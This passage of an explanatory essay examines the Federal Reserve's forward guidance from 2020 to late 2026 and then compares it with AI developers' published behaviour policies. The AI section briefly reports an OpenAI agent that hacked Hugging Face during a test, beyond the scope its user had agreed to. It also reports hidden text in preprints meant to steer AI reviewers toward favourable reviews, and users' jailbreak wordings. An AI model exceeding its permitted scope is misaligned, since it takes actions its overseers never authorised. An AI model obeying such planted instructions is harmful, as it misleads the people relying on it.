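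Eggertsson and Kohn put more weight on the Fed's decision to respond only to shortfalls in employment. Suppose that after the Fed sets its policy, employment is equally likely to turn out 1% above or 1% below its plan, and that inflation rises by half a point for every 1% that employment exceeds its maximum. A central bank that wants to avoid employment misses in both directions aims for exactly the maximum. A bank that wants to avoid only shortfalls, and gives them the same weight as misses on inflation, does best by aiming about 0.67% above the maximum, which puts inflation a third of a point over target on average. If inflation rises by only 0.1 points for every 1%, as officials roughly believed after the 2010s, the bank aims almost 1% above the maximum and inflation averages only 0.1 points over target.

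Officials expected the policy to add little to inflation because they thought inflation barely responded to employment. The effect is larger if inflation responds more strongly once workers are scarce, and Eggertsson and Kohn cite evidence that it does. They also suggest that a bank worried only about employment shortfalls will focus more on indicators that show a weak labour market. This would explain why officials relied on the employment rate and gave less weight to vacancies, but Eggertsson and Kohn offer it as a possibility that needs more research.

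Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about the average target. They estimate that the Fed's rate responded to current inflation before 2020 and strongly to average inflation afterwards. In their New Keynesian model, a central bank that responds to average inflation reacts late to a large rise in demand, because average inflation moves more slowly than current inflation. This may be compatible with Romer and Romer's findings on whether the average target held back the first rate rise. However, the estimate rests on only a few years of data, and the rate did not move for much of that time.

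Orphanides blames forward guidance itself. He argues that the Fed could have avoided the error by following a published rule that adjusted its rate to the inflation outlook, so that people could work out what to expect. In a separate study, he compared the Fed's decisions since the early 1990s with a simple rule, using the data and forecasts available at the time, and found that the only persistent departure came after the pandemic.

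None of this shows how much inflation the delay caused, and Eggertsson and Kohn chose not to estimate it. They think an earlier response would have lowered the peak somewhat and let the Fed tighten more gradually, but would not have prevented the surge. They also concede that the delay was not long, given what officials knew at the time.

### Forecast errors, supply shocks and early market tightening

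The Fed's defenders point out that almost everyone misjudged inflation. As late as the last quarter of 2021, the typical Fed official and the typical private forecaster both expected it to fall from about 5% that year to about 2.5% in 2022. If they had been right, raising rates early would have reduced employment for little benefit.

Wrong forecasts explain only part of the delay, though. With the mistaken inflation forecast of 2.5%, output 1% below trend, and a normal interest rate after inflation of 0.5% instead of Taylor's 2%, the Taylor rule gives 2.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5, or 2.75%. Officials who believed their own forecast and followed such a rule would still have set a rate well above zero, unless they meant to make up for the low inflation of earlier years.

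Supply shocks that no central bank could prevent also raised prices. New virus variants closed factories and ports, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up the price of energy and food. *Central Bank Forward Guidance* (Schembri and Globerman, 2024) cites an estimate that price movements abroad accounted for most of the rise in Canada's inflation. In the United States, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found that the tight labour market contributed little at first, but more as inflation persisted. Pierpaolo Benigno and Eggertsson found that scarce labour made supply shocks more inflationary. If so, the Fed's stimulus and the supply shocks reinforced each other.

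New Zealand's central bank raised its interest rate in October 2021 and the Bank of England did so in December, both before the Fed, but inflation still peaked at 7.3% in New Zealand and 11.1% in Britain. This only weakly supports the Fed's defenders, because Britain had a much larger rise in gas prices, and a few months' head start was too short to have much effect before inflation peaked.

Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, argued in May 2022 that markets had begun tightening before the Fed did. Once officials began discussing an end to bond purchases, the yield on two-year government bonds rose from about 0.25% in late September 2021 to about 0.75% in late December, which Waller equated with two quarter-point rate rises. The increase made borrowing more expensive, but according to Orphanides, real rates still fell over the period as a whole because expected inflation rose faster than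 yields.

Many central banks later said that in 2020 they had preferred the risk of doing too much to the risk of doing too little. Rogoff, in *The Fed Does Not Deserve All the Inflation Blame*, adds that the Fed faced strong political pressure from the left and uncertainty about inflation. He also thinks it would have raised rates sooner with a better tool against deflation, such as deeply negative interest rates. A central bank that fears a return to zero interest rates therefore has a reason to delay raising them, apart from any promise it has made.

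### The European Central Bank's schedule

The European Central Bank (ECB) responded even later, although it had no employment condition and its conditions for raising rates relied largely on inflation forecasts. It expected to hold its rate until it forecast that inflation would reach 2% well before the end of its forecast period and stay there, and until it saw enough progress in underlying inflation. In November 2021 its president, Christine Lagarde, said these conditions were very unlikely to be met in 2022.

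The ECB had also promised to keep buying bonds until shortly before its first rate rise, and it set the dates of its purchases long in advance. In December 2020 it committed to buying bonds under its pandemic programme until at least March 2022. A year later it announced that it would buy €40 billion of bonds a month under another programme in the second quarter of 2022, €30 billion a month in the third, and €20 billion a month after that. By early March 2022, investors expected inflation of more than 4% over the next two years, up from 2.6%, and the expected real rate was about −4%. The ECB shortened its schedule but kept buying until the end of June. It raised its rate on 21 July, when inflation was above 8%.

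The ECB's record complicates the American debate because it suggests that a central bank can respond late to inflation without an ambitious employment goal, and that conditions based on forecasts don't help much when the forecasts are wrong. Both banks, however, insisted on ending asset purchases before raising rates. Two members of the ECB's governing council later said that the bank's guidance may have kept the rate unchanged for too long.

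### June 2022: 75 basis points instead of 50

In May 2022 the Fed raised its rate by half a point, and Powell said further half-point rises should be on the table for the next couple of meetings if the economy developed as expected. He added that the committee was not actively considering a three-quarter-point rise. On 10 June, official figures showed consumer price inflation of 8.6%, higher than forecasters had predicted. The same day, a University of Michigan survey found that households expected inflation of 3.3% a year over the next five to ten years, the highest figure since 2008.

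Fed officials do not comment on policy in the days before a meeting, so Powell could not correct what he had said. On the Monday before the meeting, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the committee was likely to consider a rise of 75 basis points, and by the time it met, investors were nearly certain it would raise rates by that much. It did so on 15 June. Powell cited both figures and called the survey result "quite eye-catching". The university later revised that result to 3.1%. Esther George of the Kansas City Fed voted for the half-point rise that the Fed had signalled, because she thought the larger one would add to uncertainty about policy.

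Share prices rose that day, so the departure from guidance did little immediate harm. Powell had made his guidance conditional on events, which had plainly changed. From mid-2021, the committee could have said the same of its September 2020 guidance. In July the ECB also departed from its guidance, raising rates by 50 basis points after saying in June that it intended to raise them by 25.

### The cost of bringing inflation down

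By July 2023 the Fed's rate was between 5.25% and 5.5%. Inflation fell from a peak of 6.8% in June 2022 to about 2.5% two years later, while unemployment rose by less than a point, to a little over 4%. The American economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024, although Okun's 1978 estimate implied that a 4.3-point fall in inflation would mean a loss of 43% of a year's output.

The late response also did harm in other ways. Over the four years after August 2020, prices rose more than twice as much as they would have at a steady 2% a year, and nobody planned to reverse the excess. Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that the late start forced the Fed to tighten more abruptly, which may have contributed to financial instability. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after higher interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. Inflation was still above 2% at the end of 2025.

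The Fed's credibility is one explanation for why inflation fell without a recession. Under Volcker, forecasters took years to believe that inflation would stay down, but in 2021 and 2022 market measures of long-term inflation expectations hardly moved. Firms and workers who already expect inflation to return to 2% don't need a recession to convince them. But inflation could also have fallen without a recession because supply recovered, or because employers with many vacancies could hire fewer people without dismissing anyone. Probably all three helped, but we can't tell how much each contributed from the absence of a recession alone.

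The stable expectations also show that investors did not take the guidance literally. Read literally, it committed the Fed to accept any inflation rate until employment reached its maximum, and investors who believed that would have expected high inflation for years. They must have assumed that the Fed would abandon its guidance if inflation became serious. They were right to trust the 2% target more than the promise about interest rates.

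This trust may have misled the Fed. Eggertsson and Kohn think stable inflation expectations strengthened officials' belief that inflation would fall without much action from them. But investors expected low inflation partly because they were counting on the Fed to act, so their expectations did not justify waiting. Bernanke and Woodford had warned of a similar problem in 1997.

### The 2025 framework review

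Powell said in November 2022 that he probably would not again promise to wait for both maximum employment and price stability. The Fed began another review of its strategy in 2025. In *Pandemic and War Inflation*, part of the committee's background material, Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman (2025) compared the inflation surge across countries and asked whether central banks' frameworks had affected their responses.

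On 22 August 2025, Powell announced that the Fed had dropped its plan to make up for low inflation with a period above 2%. He said there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that arrived soon after the Fed announced the plan in 2020. The Fed also removed the reference to "shortfalls" of employment, though it still said employment could sometimes exceed its estimate of maximum employment without endangering price stability. It restored its earlier commitment to a balanced approach when its two goals conflict, and Powell said it might need to act before inflation rose if the labour market was too tight.

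The committee defined maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain while prices are stable. Eggertsson and Kohn had recommended almost the same definition in 2023. Under that definition, officials could not easily have claimed in late 2021 that employment was still too low while inflation was at 5%.

The 2025 changes apply to the Fed's general strategy. The committee put the September 2020 conditions in the statement it issued after an ordinary meeting, and it can still set similar ones the next time its rate reaches zero.

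## The retreat from forward guidance, 2022 to December 2026

The Fed had stopped giving guidance of that kind three years before it rewrote its strategy. In July 2022, after a second consecutive rise of 75 basis points, Powell said the committee would now decide meeting by meeting, and the European Central Bank adopted the same approach that month. Fed officials still published their projections for the policy rate every quarter, though, and the committee's statements still contained phrases that investors searched for clues. Most of those phrases disappeared in 2026, when Kevin Warsh became chairman.

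### Scenarios at the Bank of England

In 2023 the Bank of England, which had badly underestimated the rise in inflation, asked Ben Bernanke to review how it made and used forecasts, and he reported in April 2024. The Bank's main forecast was hard to interpret because it assumed that the policy rate would follow the path investors expected. If investors expect a rate of 5%, and the Bank forecasts that inflation will then fall to 1.5%, below its 2% target, the Bank is hinting that 5% is too high without saying what rate it would prefer. A newspaper reader may conclude that the Bank plans to miss its target.

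Bernanke advised the Bank to give this single forecast less prominence and publish scenarios beside it, such as one in which energy prices jump again. He left open whether the Bank should also publish a forecast of its own interest rate.

A central bank can use scenarios to explain its reaction function without committing to a path for rates. It can say in advance that it would raise its rate to 5% if wages accelerated and cut it to 4% if they didn't, and later do either without breaking its word. But people may treat one of the scenarios as the forecast, and the bank has to choose a few cases out of many. Warsh knew the British debate, having reviewed the transparency of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee in 2014. As Fed chairman, he declined to give either a path or the conditions for a move.

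### What Warsh changed

Warsh took over from Powell on 22 May 2026. On 17 June, after his first meeting, the committee issued a 132-word statement, down from 341 words in April, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Derivative Path's *FOMC Side by Side Comparison* (2026) shows both texts. In April the committee still described what it would consider in deciding "the extent and timing of additional adjustments" to its rate. The latest adjustments had been cuts, so "additional" suggested more of them. Three voters agreed with April's decision to hold the rate but dissented because they did not want the statement to lean towards cuts. In June the committee dropped the sentence, and the vote was unanimous.

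Policymakers were unanimous for different reasons. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Warsh said some colleagues thought guidance was wrong for the moment, while others thought the Fed should not give it at all. He left the question to a communications task force, one of five he set up, and hoped most of the five would finish by the end of the year. He also declined to submit an interest rate projection, though he encouraged his 18 colleagues to keep submitting theirs.

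| Meeting | Policy rate | Vote | Projections by the other 18 officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 12–0 | 9 expected at least one rise in 2026 |
| 29 July | Held | 9–3 | None due |
| 16 September | Raised to 3.75–4% | 12–0 | 16 expected another rise in 2026 |
| 28 October | Held | 10–2 | None due |

In October Warsh announced that the committee would also vote less often. It will still meet eight times in 2027, but the October meeting will cover long-term strategy, with no vote and no statement. In 2028 it will hold two such meetings. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Fed sẽ không bỏ phiếu về lãi suất* reports that Warsh has also shortened press conferences from about 45 minutes to about 30.

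### The case for saying less

In his August speech at the Jackson Hole conference, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) accepted that forward guidance had been essential in the financial crisis, but argued that in normal times officials who make "quasi-commitments" about interest rates limit their freedom to decide correctly later. His main example was the Fed's late response to inflation in 2021. He also cited evidence from Eric Engstrom, a Fed economist, that investors and forecasters are too slow to move away from officials' earlier projections and so make predictable errors.

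The example of 2021 is stronger evidence against guidance with strict conditions than against other kinds. The sentence that the committee deleted in June 2026 contained no conditions, so it seems unlikely to have constrained officials as much. Tim Mahedy, who writes a newsletter on the Fed, thinks, however, that the weaker guidance of recent years had a similar effect. In *Way Too Early Takes on the October FOMC Meeting* (Mahedy, 2026), he agrees with Warsh that officials were increasingly constrained by their published forecasts, though he considers the change badly managed.

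Warsh also argues that forward guidance makes it harder for the Fed to learn from markets. He told reporters in June that market prices are probably the most important information central bankers have, but that they are useless if investors are only "reflecting back what we've said". At Jackson Hole he called this a hall-of-mirrors problem and cited Morris and Shin, and Stein and Sunderam, whose models show how a central bank and investors can mislead each other. He wants investors to study the economy and form their own views, so that the Fed can read those views in prices.

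He also refused to commit to an explicit reaction function. He said that economists don't understand the economy well enough for a simple formula such as the Taylor rule, and that the factors that matter most for policy change over time.

### Refusing to promise and refusing to explain

Jan Hatzius, the chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, doubts that prices will become more informative if the Fed says less. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh told Wall Street he'd be sharing less*, quotes Hatzius's argument that traders in short-term interest rates price what they think the Fed will do, "not what it should do". They will still do this when the Fed explains less, but with poorer information.

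Suppose an inflation report leads investors to expect inflation 0.2 points higher next year. If they think the Fed raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, they will expect a rate 0.3 points higher. If they think it raises its rate by only half a point, they will expect a rate 0.1 points higher. A Fed official who sees the expected rate rise by 0.1 points can't tell whether investors expect little extra inflation or expect the Fed to respond weakly to it. To infer their inflation forecast from the rate they expect, the official has to know how they think the Fed responds to inflation, which is easier if the Fed has told them how it will respond.

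Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, makes the same point in Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach*. She wants the Fed to describe how its future policy depends on the economy, and argues that otherwise it "won't be able to infer the market's view". Her argument is a serious problem for Warsh's position, because his objection to promises does not apply to conditional explanations. A bank that explains what would lead it to raise rates can still leave them unchanged if that doesn't happen. Conditions can still bind a bank if it states them too rigidly, as the Fed did in 2020, but that is a reason to word them carefully.

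When a reporter asked Warsh in June what he would need to see before raising rates, Warsh replied that he had nothing to add to the statement. Jeremy Siegel, a retired finance professor, accepts the case for less guidance but thinks central bankers still have to explain the economic framework behind their decisions. After the July press conference, he wrote that Warsh had fallen well short of this.

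Warsh partly answered the criticism in August. He said the Fed had to be confident that underlying inflation was moving to 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed", and otherwise it had "work to do". In September he announced that inflation had not met this standard, and the committee raised its rate. People could therefore connect the decision to a test he had published three weeks earlier. But he had not said what speed was sufficient or how far the rate would rise if inflation fell too slowly, so two investors could accept the test and still expect very different rates.

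The Clark Center, which surveys academic economists, asked its finance panel whether substantially less guidance and communication would measurably improve how financial markets function during Warsh's four-year term. Weighted by the panellists' confidence in their answers, 12% agreed, 31% were uncertain, 53% disagreed and 3% strongly disagreed. Two of the uncertain panellists were Stefan Nagel, who expected more volatility but thought recent guidance had also caused confusion, and Douglas Diamond, who said guidance had worked badly in the 2020s and was most useful when rates are near zero. The question was only about markets, so an economist could expect rougher markets and still accept Warsh's main claim, that the Fed will make better decisions with less guidance.

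### Other officials fill the silence

Investors looked elsewhere for the path of interest rates. In June, nine officials' projections of a rate rise pushed share prices down and bond yields up, according to Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach* (2026). The two-year Treasury yield rose from 4.05% before the meeting to 4.16% the next day. Warsh tried to play down the projections, joking that his colleagues had submitted them in pencil, with big erasers. Rugaber (2026) suggested that month that dropping guidance might give the Fed's other policymakers more power, and Hatzius later warned that the loudest of them would move markets most, even if few on the committee shared their views.

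The dispute over the December meeting fits this prediction. According to the minutes of the October meeting, almost all officials expected further rate rises, and a couple mentioned a half-point rise in December if inflation stayed high. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, then argued publicly for either a half-point rise or a quarter-point rise with a clear signal that another would follow in January. John Williams of the New York Fed and Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed preferred to move gradually. Previous chairs might have indicated which side was winning. Fed officials made more public appearances in two weeks of November than in any comparable period since the start of 2025, according to a Bank of America count reported by Mint.

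Waller's second option shows how guidance can replace part of a rate rise. If the Fed raises rates by half a point in December and leaves them there, the average policy rate over the next two years is 0.5 points higher. If it raises them by a quarter point in December and another quarter seven weeks later, and investors are certain of both, the average is 0.48 points higher, so the two-year yield should rise almost as much. But if the Fed gives no signal and investors see only an even chance of the January rise, they expect an average about 0.37 points higher. A committee that won't signal its next move has to raise rates by more at once to have the same effect on borrowers. This is the converse of Woodford's 2005 argument for predictable policy.

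Waller was asking for the kind of signal that Warsh rejects. Meanwhile, banks published their own interest rate paths. The officials' median projection in September put the policy rate at about 4.1% at the end of 2027, but in late November JPMorgan, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank all expected a rate between 4.5% and 4.75% by March 2027, according to *Fed-Zinsentscheid am 9. Dezember* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

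### Have markets become more volatile?

Between the June and July meetings, yields on government bonds rose sharply although the Fed took no action. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for July, Warsh said some of the increases ranked around the top tenth of such changes in two decades. He thought reduced guidance might have contributed, and he welcomed the result because, in his view, investors were learning "to play the ball, not the referee". With eight meetings a year, a change in the top tenth happens about every 15 months, so one such change is little evidence that reduced guidance made a difference. It also doesn't show whether investors were responding to the economy or guessing about the Fed.

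The September meeting is more informative because the decision and the press conference were half an hour apart. Investors had expected the rise, and prices hardly moved when the Fed announced it. Shares and bonds fell while Warsh was speaking, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 2%, according to The Business Times' *Big questions remain if the Fed's rate increase is a one-off*. Warsh refused to say whether more rises would follow, but he also called the economy strong and said that policy was not yet restrictive, remarks that would have lowered prices under any chairman. The ten-year yield closed above 5% for the first time since 2007, but Global Times' *US Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reports that it rose only two basis points that day.

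George Pearkes of Bespoke Investment Group, a research firm, told Hürriyet Daily News in June that guidance had held down volatility and so lowered borrowing costs. He estimated that mortgage rates might be a quarter point higher without it, which he considered a modest effect. On a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, a rate of 7% instead of 6.75% costs about $67 more a month. Nobody can yet check his estimate, because too much else has affected interest rates since June.

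The war with Iran pushed up energy prices, which rose again in the weeks before the October meeting. Import tariffs and heavy spending on AI data centres also added to inflation. In early September President Trump threatened to stop trade with countries that run surpluses with the United States if the Fed did not cut rates. He had been trying for more than a year to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook, and had chosen Warsh expecting him to lower rates. According to Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026), investors' doubts about Warsh's independence helped push him towards a hard line on inflation.

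These doubts make silence harder to interpret. When a chairman under pressure to cut rates won't say what would make him raise them, investors can't tell whether he is keeping an open mind or deferring to the president. The September rate rise was better evidence than any statement, for the same reason as in the reputation models of the 1980s. Warsh calls results the only true test of the Fed's credibility. But his private contacts with Trump still raise the question of deference. On 3 December Trump said Warsh had called him that morning. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) notes that earlier calls Trump revealed do not appear in the calendars the Fed publishes, whereas Powell had disclosed several of his meetings with the president.

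Ehrmann and colleagues found that short-dated guidance can unsettle yields more than no guidance does, but their evidence comes from periods when rates were near zero. If this also holds at a policy rate of 4%, removing a vague sentence from the statement could make markets calmer. The Fed still gives some guidance through its 18 published projections, which specify a rate but not the reasons for each official's view.

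### The December meeting and the review

The committee's next meeting was due on 8 and 9 December, and Warsh had still given no signal about the rate rise investors expected. The committee was also due to publish new projections, but Warsh had said in October that he did not plan to contribute one.

The communications task force, whose remit includes the projections, the press conferences and the minutes, had not yet published proposals. Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged* reports that Warsh said in October that some of the five groups might miss the year-end deadline. The committee will decide which of the task force's proposals to adopt. In June, its members disagreed about whether they were dropping guidance temporarily or permanently.

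## AI systems with published policies and how people adapt to them

While the Fed was shortening its statements, AI developers were publishing longer ones about how their systems should behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution for Claude. Anthropic and several other developers also publish safety frameworks describing what they will do when a model becomes capable of causing serious harm. People can read these documents and adjust to them, much as bond traders adjust to the Fed's statements.

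### What the developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) outlines how the company's models should behave, including whose instructions take priority, which much of the document concerns. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). For example, if a developer builds a bot that only answers with one haiku, and a user asks for three, the model should write one. Root rules come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A user can explicitly set aside a user-level rule, and a guideline is a default that the model may drop if the context suggests it.

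On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should work out what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally.

Anthropic puts less weight on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with the judgment that Anthropic tries to cultivate in training, and explains the company's reasons at length. Anthropic published the first constitution in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reported that Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they did not cover.

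Anthropic was training Claude on the text of its new constitution before publishing it. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. Until then, users had been adapting to a policy they could only infer from Claude's answers.

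### Aims, pledges and visible breaches

Most statements about how a model behaves are closer to Delphic guidance than to Odyssean commitments, and many are only aims. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI warns that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit the document. Developers' pledges about their own conduct are closer to binding commitments. Most of these pledges are in safety frameworks, but OpenAI also made some public commitments about training and deployment in the Spec, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

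| Statement | Type | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| How a model should answer users | Aim | Anyone who tests the model |
| Anthropic will publish reports on the risks of its models | Pledge | Anyone |
| Anthropic will test models every three months (2023 version) | Pledge | Mainly its own staff |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards are inadequate (until February 2026) | Pledge, open to revision | Mainly its own staff |

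Outsiders can't check every statement about a model's behaviour from its answers. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) extracted 572 rules from the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. A panel of three AI models judged by majority vote that an assistant could keep or break 68% of them in a single response. Rhodes and Singer compared some of the panel's decisions with a human expert's, and correcting for the panel's errors raised the figure to 82%.

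Breaches of a developer's pledges are harder to see. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of the tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) keeps this account on its policy page and says the lapses posed minimal risk. The company also lengthened the interval between tests to six months. Without its report, outsiders would probably never have learned of the late tests.

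Governments have begun to give AI companies' published pledges legal force. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Under the Californian law, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its published framework. The developer may still change the framework, and even withdraw a pledge, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

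Developers revise these documents often. OpenAI updated the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026 and publishes a log of the changes. It reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it adopted some of them after surveying more than 1,000 people. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by July 2026, five of them that year. It posts marked-up copies of most versions to show what changed.

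In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec that models acting on a user's behalf should minimise irreversible side effects and disclose them. In October 2026 it moved the principle from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regretted the change but noted that it may make no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

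### How far models follow their policies

In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well its own models complied with its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations, each meant to test one clause of the Spec. A grading model read the Spec, the answer and a note on what compliance required, then scored the answer from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant.

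GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, complied with the Spec in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The last two differ by only about 12 answers, which could easily be chance. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o comes from changes in the Spec, because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the clauses. Guo and Wolfe also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores weight every clause equally. They tested everyday conversations without trick questions.

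In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford proposed as a minimum standard that a company's model should follow the company's rules, as judged by the company's own model. They found that Anthropic met this standard for 82% of test prompts, OpenAI for 76% and Google for 64%. These scores are not directly comparable, because they tested Anthropic against its 2023 constitution and Google against a 2022 list of rules for an earlier chatbot.

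Some failures came from the wording of the rules. Under OpenAI's Spec, models had to try to prevent imminent harm, but also stick to generic advice and disclaimers. When a prompt described an emergency, the models gave CPR instructions, which could save a life. The judges marked these answers as violations because they were too specific.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by generating over 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by half, with no caveats. Three AI judges decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Spec.

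All five models passed on 76% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, but on only 18% of 1,000 requests where OpenAI's models had disagreed most. The share on which all five failed rose from 1.1% to 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues blame most of these joint failures on the Spec, arguing that if several quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. This is plausible, but models from one company may also share a fault. The judges agreed with one another on only about 70% of the answers.

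Rhodes and Singer found that one model's score changed by as much as 22 points out of 100 when a different judge graded the same answers, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. They also found no reliable sign that models follow their own developer's document better than other companies' models do, after adjusting for how demanding each document is. High scores may therefore show only that most well-trained models behave alike.

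Anthropic's own test is designed to avoid this problem. An AI investigator invents situations in which the constitution calls for different behavior than a generally well-behaved model would show, and a grader scores the result from −3 to +3. An unofficial summary, *Constitutional Adherence*, describes the method but does not give the scores.

Guo and Wolfe's public test also left out agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI tests those internally. The best-known breach involved an agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, as OpenAI disclosed in 2026. The Spec had said for almost a year that agents should act only within a scope the user had agreed to. OpenAI wrote in the October revision that its models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or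 an evaluation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It kept the right to revise the policy, and warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Many readers nevertheless took the promise to pause as an Odyssean commitment.

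Anthropic softened its policy in stages. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective.

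Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. It replaces the fixed requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Under an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over other developers, but it no longer promises to do so without one.

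Anthropic argued mainly that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

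Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told *Time* that the change suggested Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with its models. He worried that without fixed thresholds to trigger a halt, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Competition is a serious reason for Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, because a pause does little good if others build the same system a few months later. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem. It never had to pause while the pledge lasted, because it judged its safeguards adequate for every model it released. The episode therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its word if that had required a real sacrifice.

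In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not replace the old commitment. Later that month, version 3.2 did more to help outsiders check on the company by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

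### Writing and behaving for a machine

There is little research on how people adapt to the Model Spec or the constitution. The best evidence comes from automated readers and assessors whose preferences people know or think they know.

Computer programs have been reading American companies' reports for two decades. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016. They used the regulator's server logs to identify downloads by computer programs, which rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that could expect more of these downloads wrote reports that software could parse more easily, for example with cleaner tables. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability.

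In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial writing, and investors began using it in programs that read company reports. Companies whose reports had many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words relative to negative words from an older, general-purpose dictionary. Their managers had evidently learned which words the programs counted, and the list became a less reliable way to detect bad news in their reports.

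People also adapt to what they merely assume about a machine. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants for *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). People who believed that an AI would assess them, for a job for example, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor. They did so because of a common belief that AI values analytical qualities most, and the effect weakened when the researchers challenged that belief. An employer who uses AI assessment may therefore choose among applicants who are all trying to match the same assumed preference.

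Website owners want AI systems to cite them in their answers. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues tested ways to achieve this on 10,000 search queries. Adding quotations, statistics or citations to a page raised its share of the AI's answer by up to about 40%, whereas stuffing it with keywords did little. When the researchers added citations to all the competing pages at once, as would happen if every owner adopted the method, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115%, while the top-ranked page lost about 30% on average. The experiment shows what website owners could gain by rewriting their pages, but not how many have done so.

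Scientists have also tried to manipulate AI readers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints that used white text or tiny print to hide instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. In *Are We There Yet?*, Rui Ye and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that such text could inflate an AI reviewer's ratings. In their simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews caused 12% of the papers ranked in the top 30% to drop out of that group.

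Some users also look for wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic's 2024 plans for stronger safeguards included rewards for reporting such methods, monitoring for new ones, and rapid patches. Each patch changes how the model responds, so users who want to get around it have to adapt again.

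## Where the comparison between a central bank and an AI holds and where it fails

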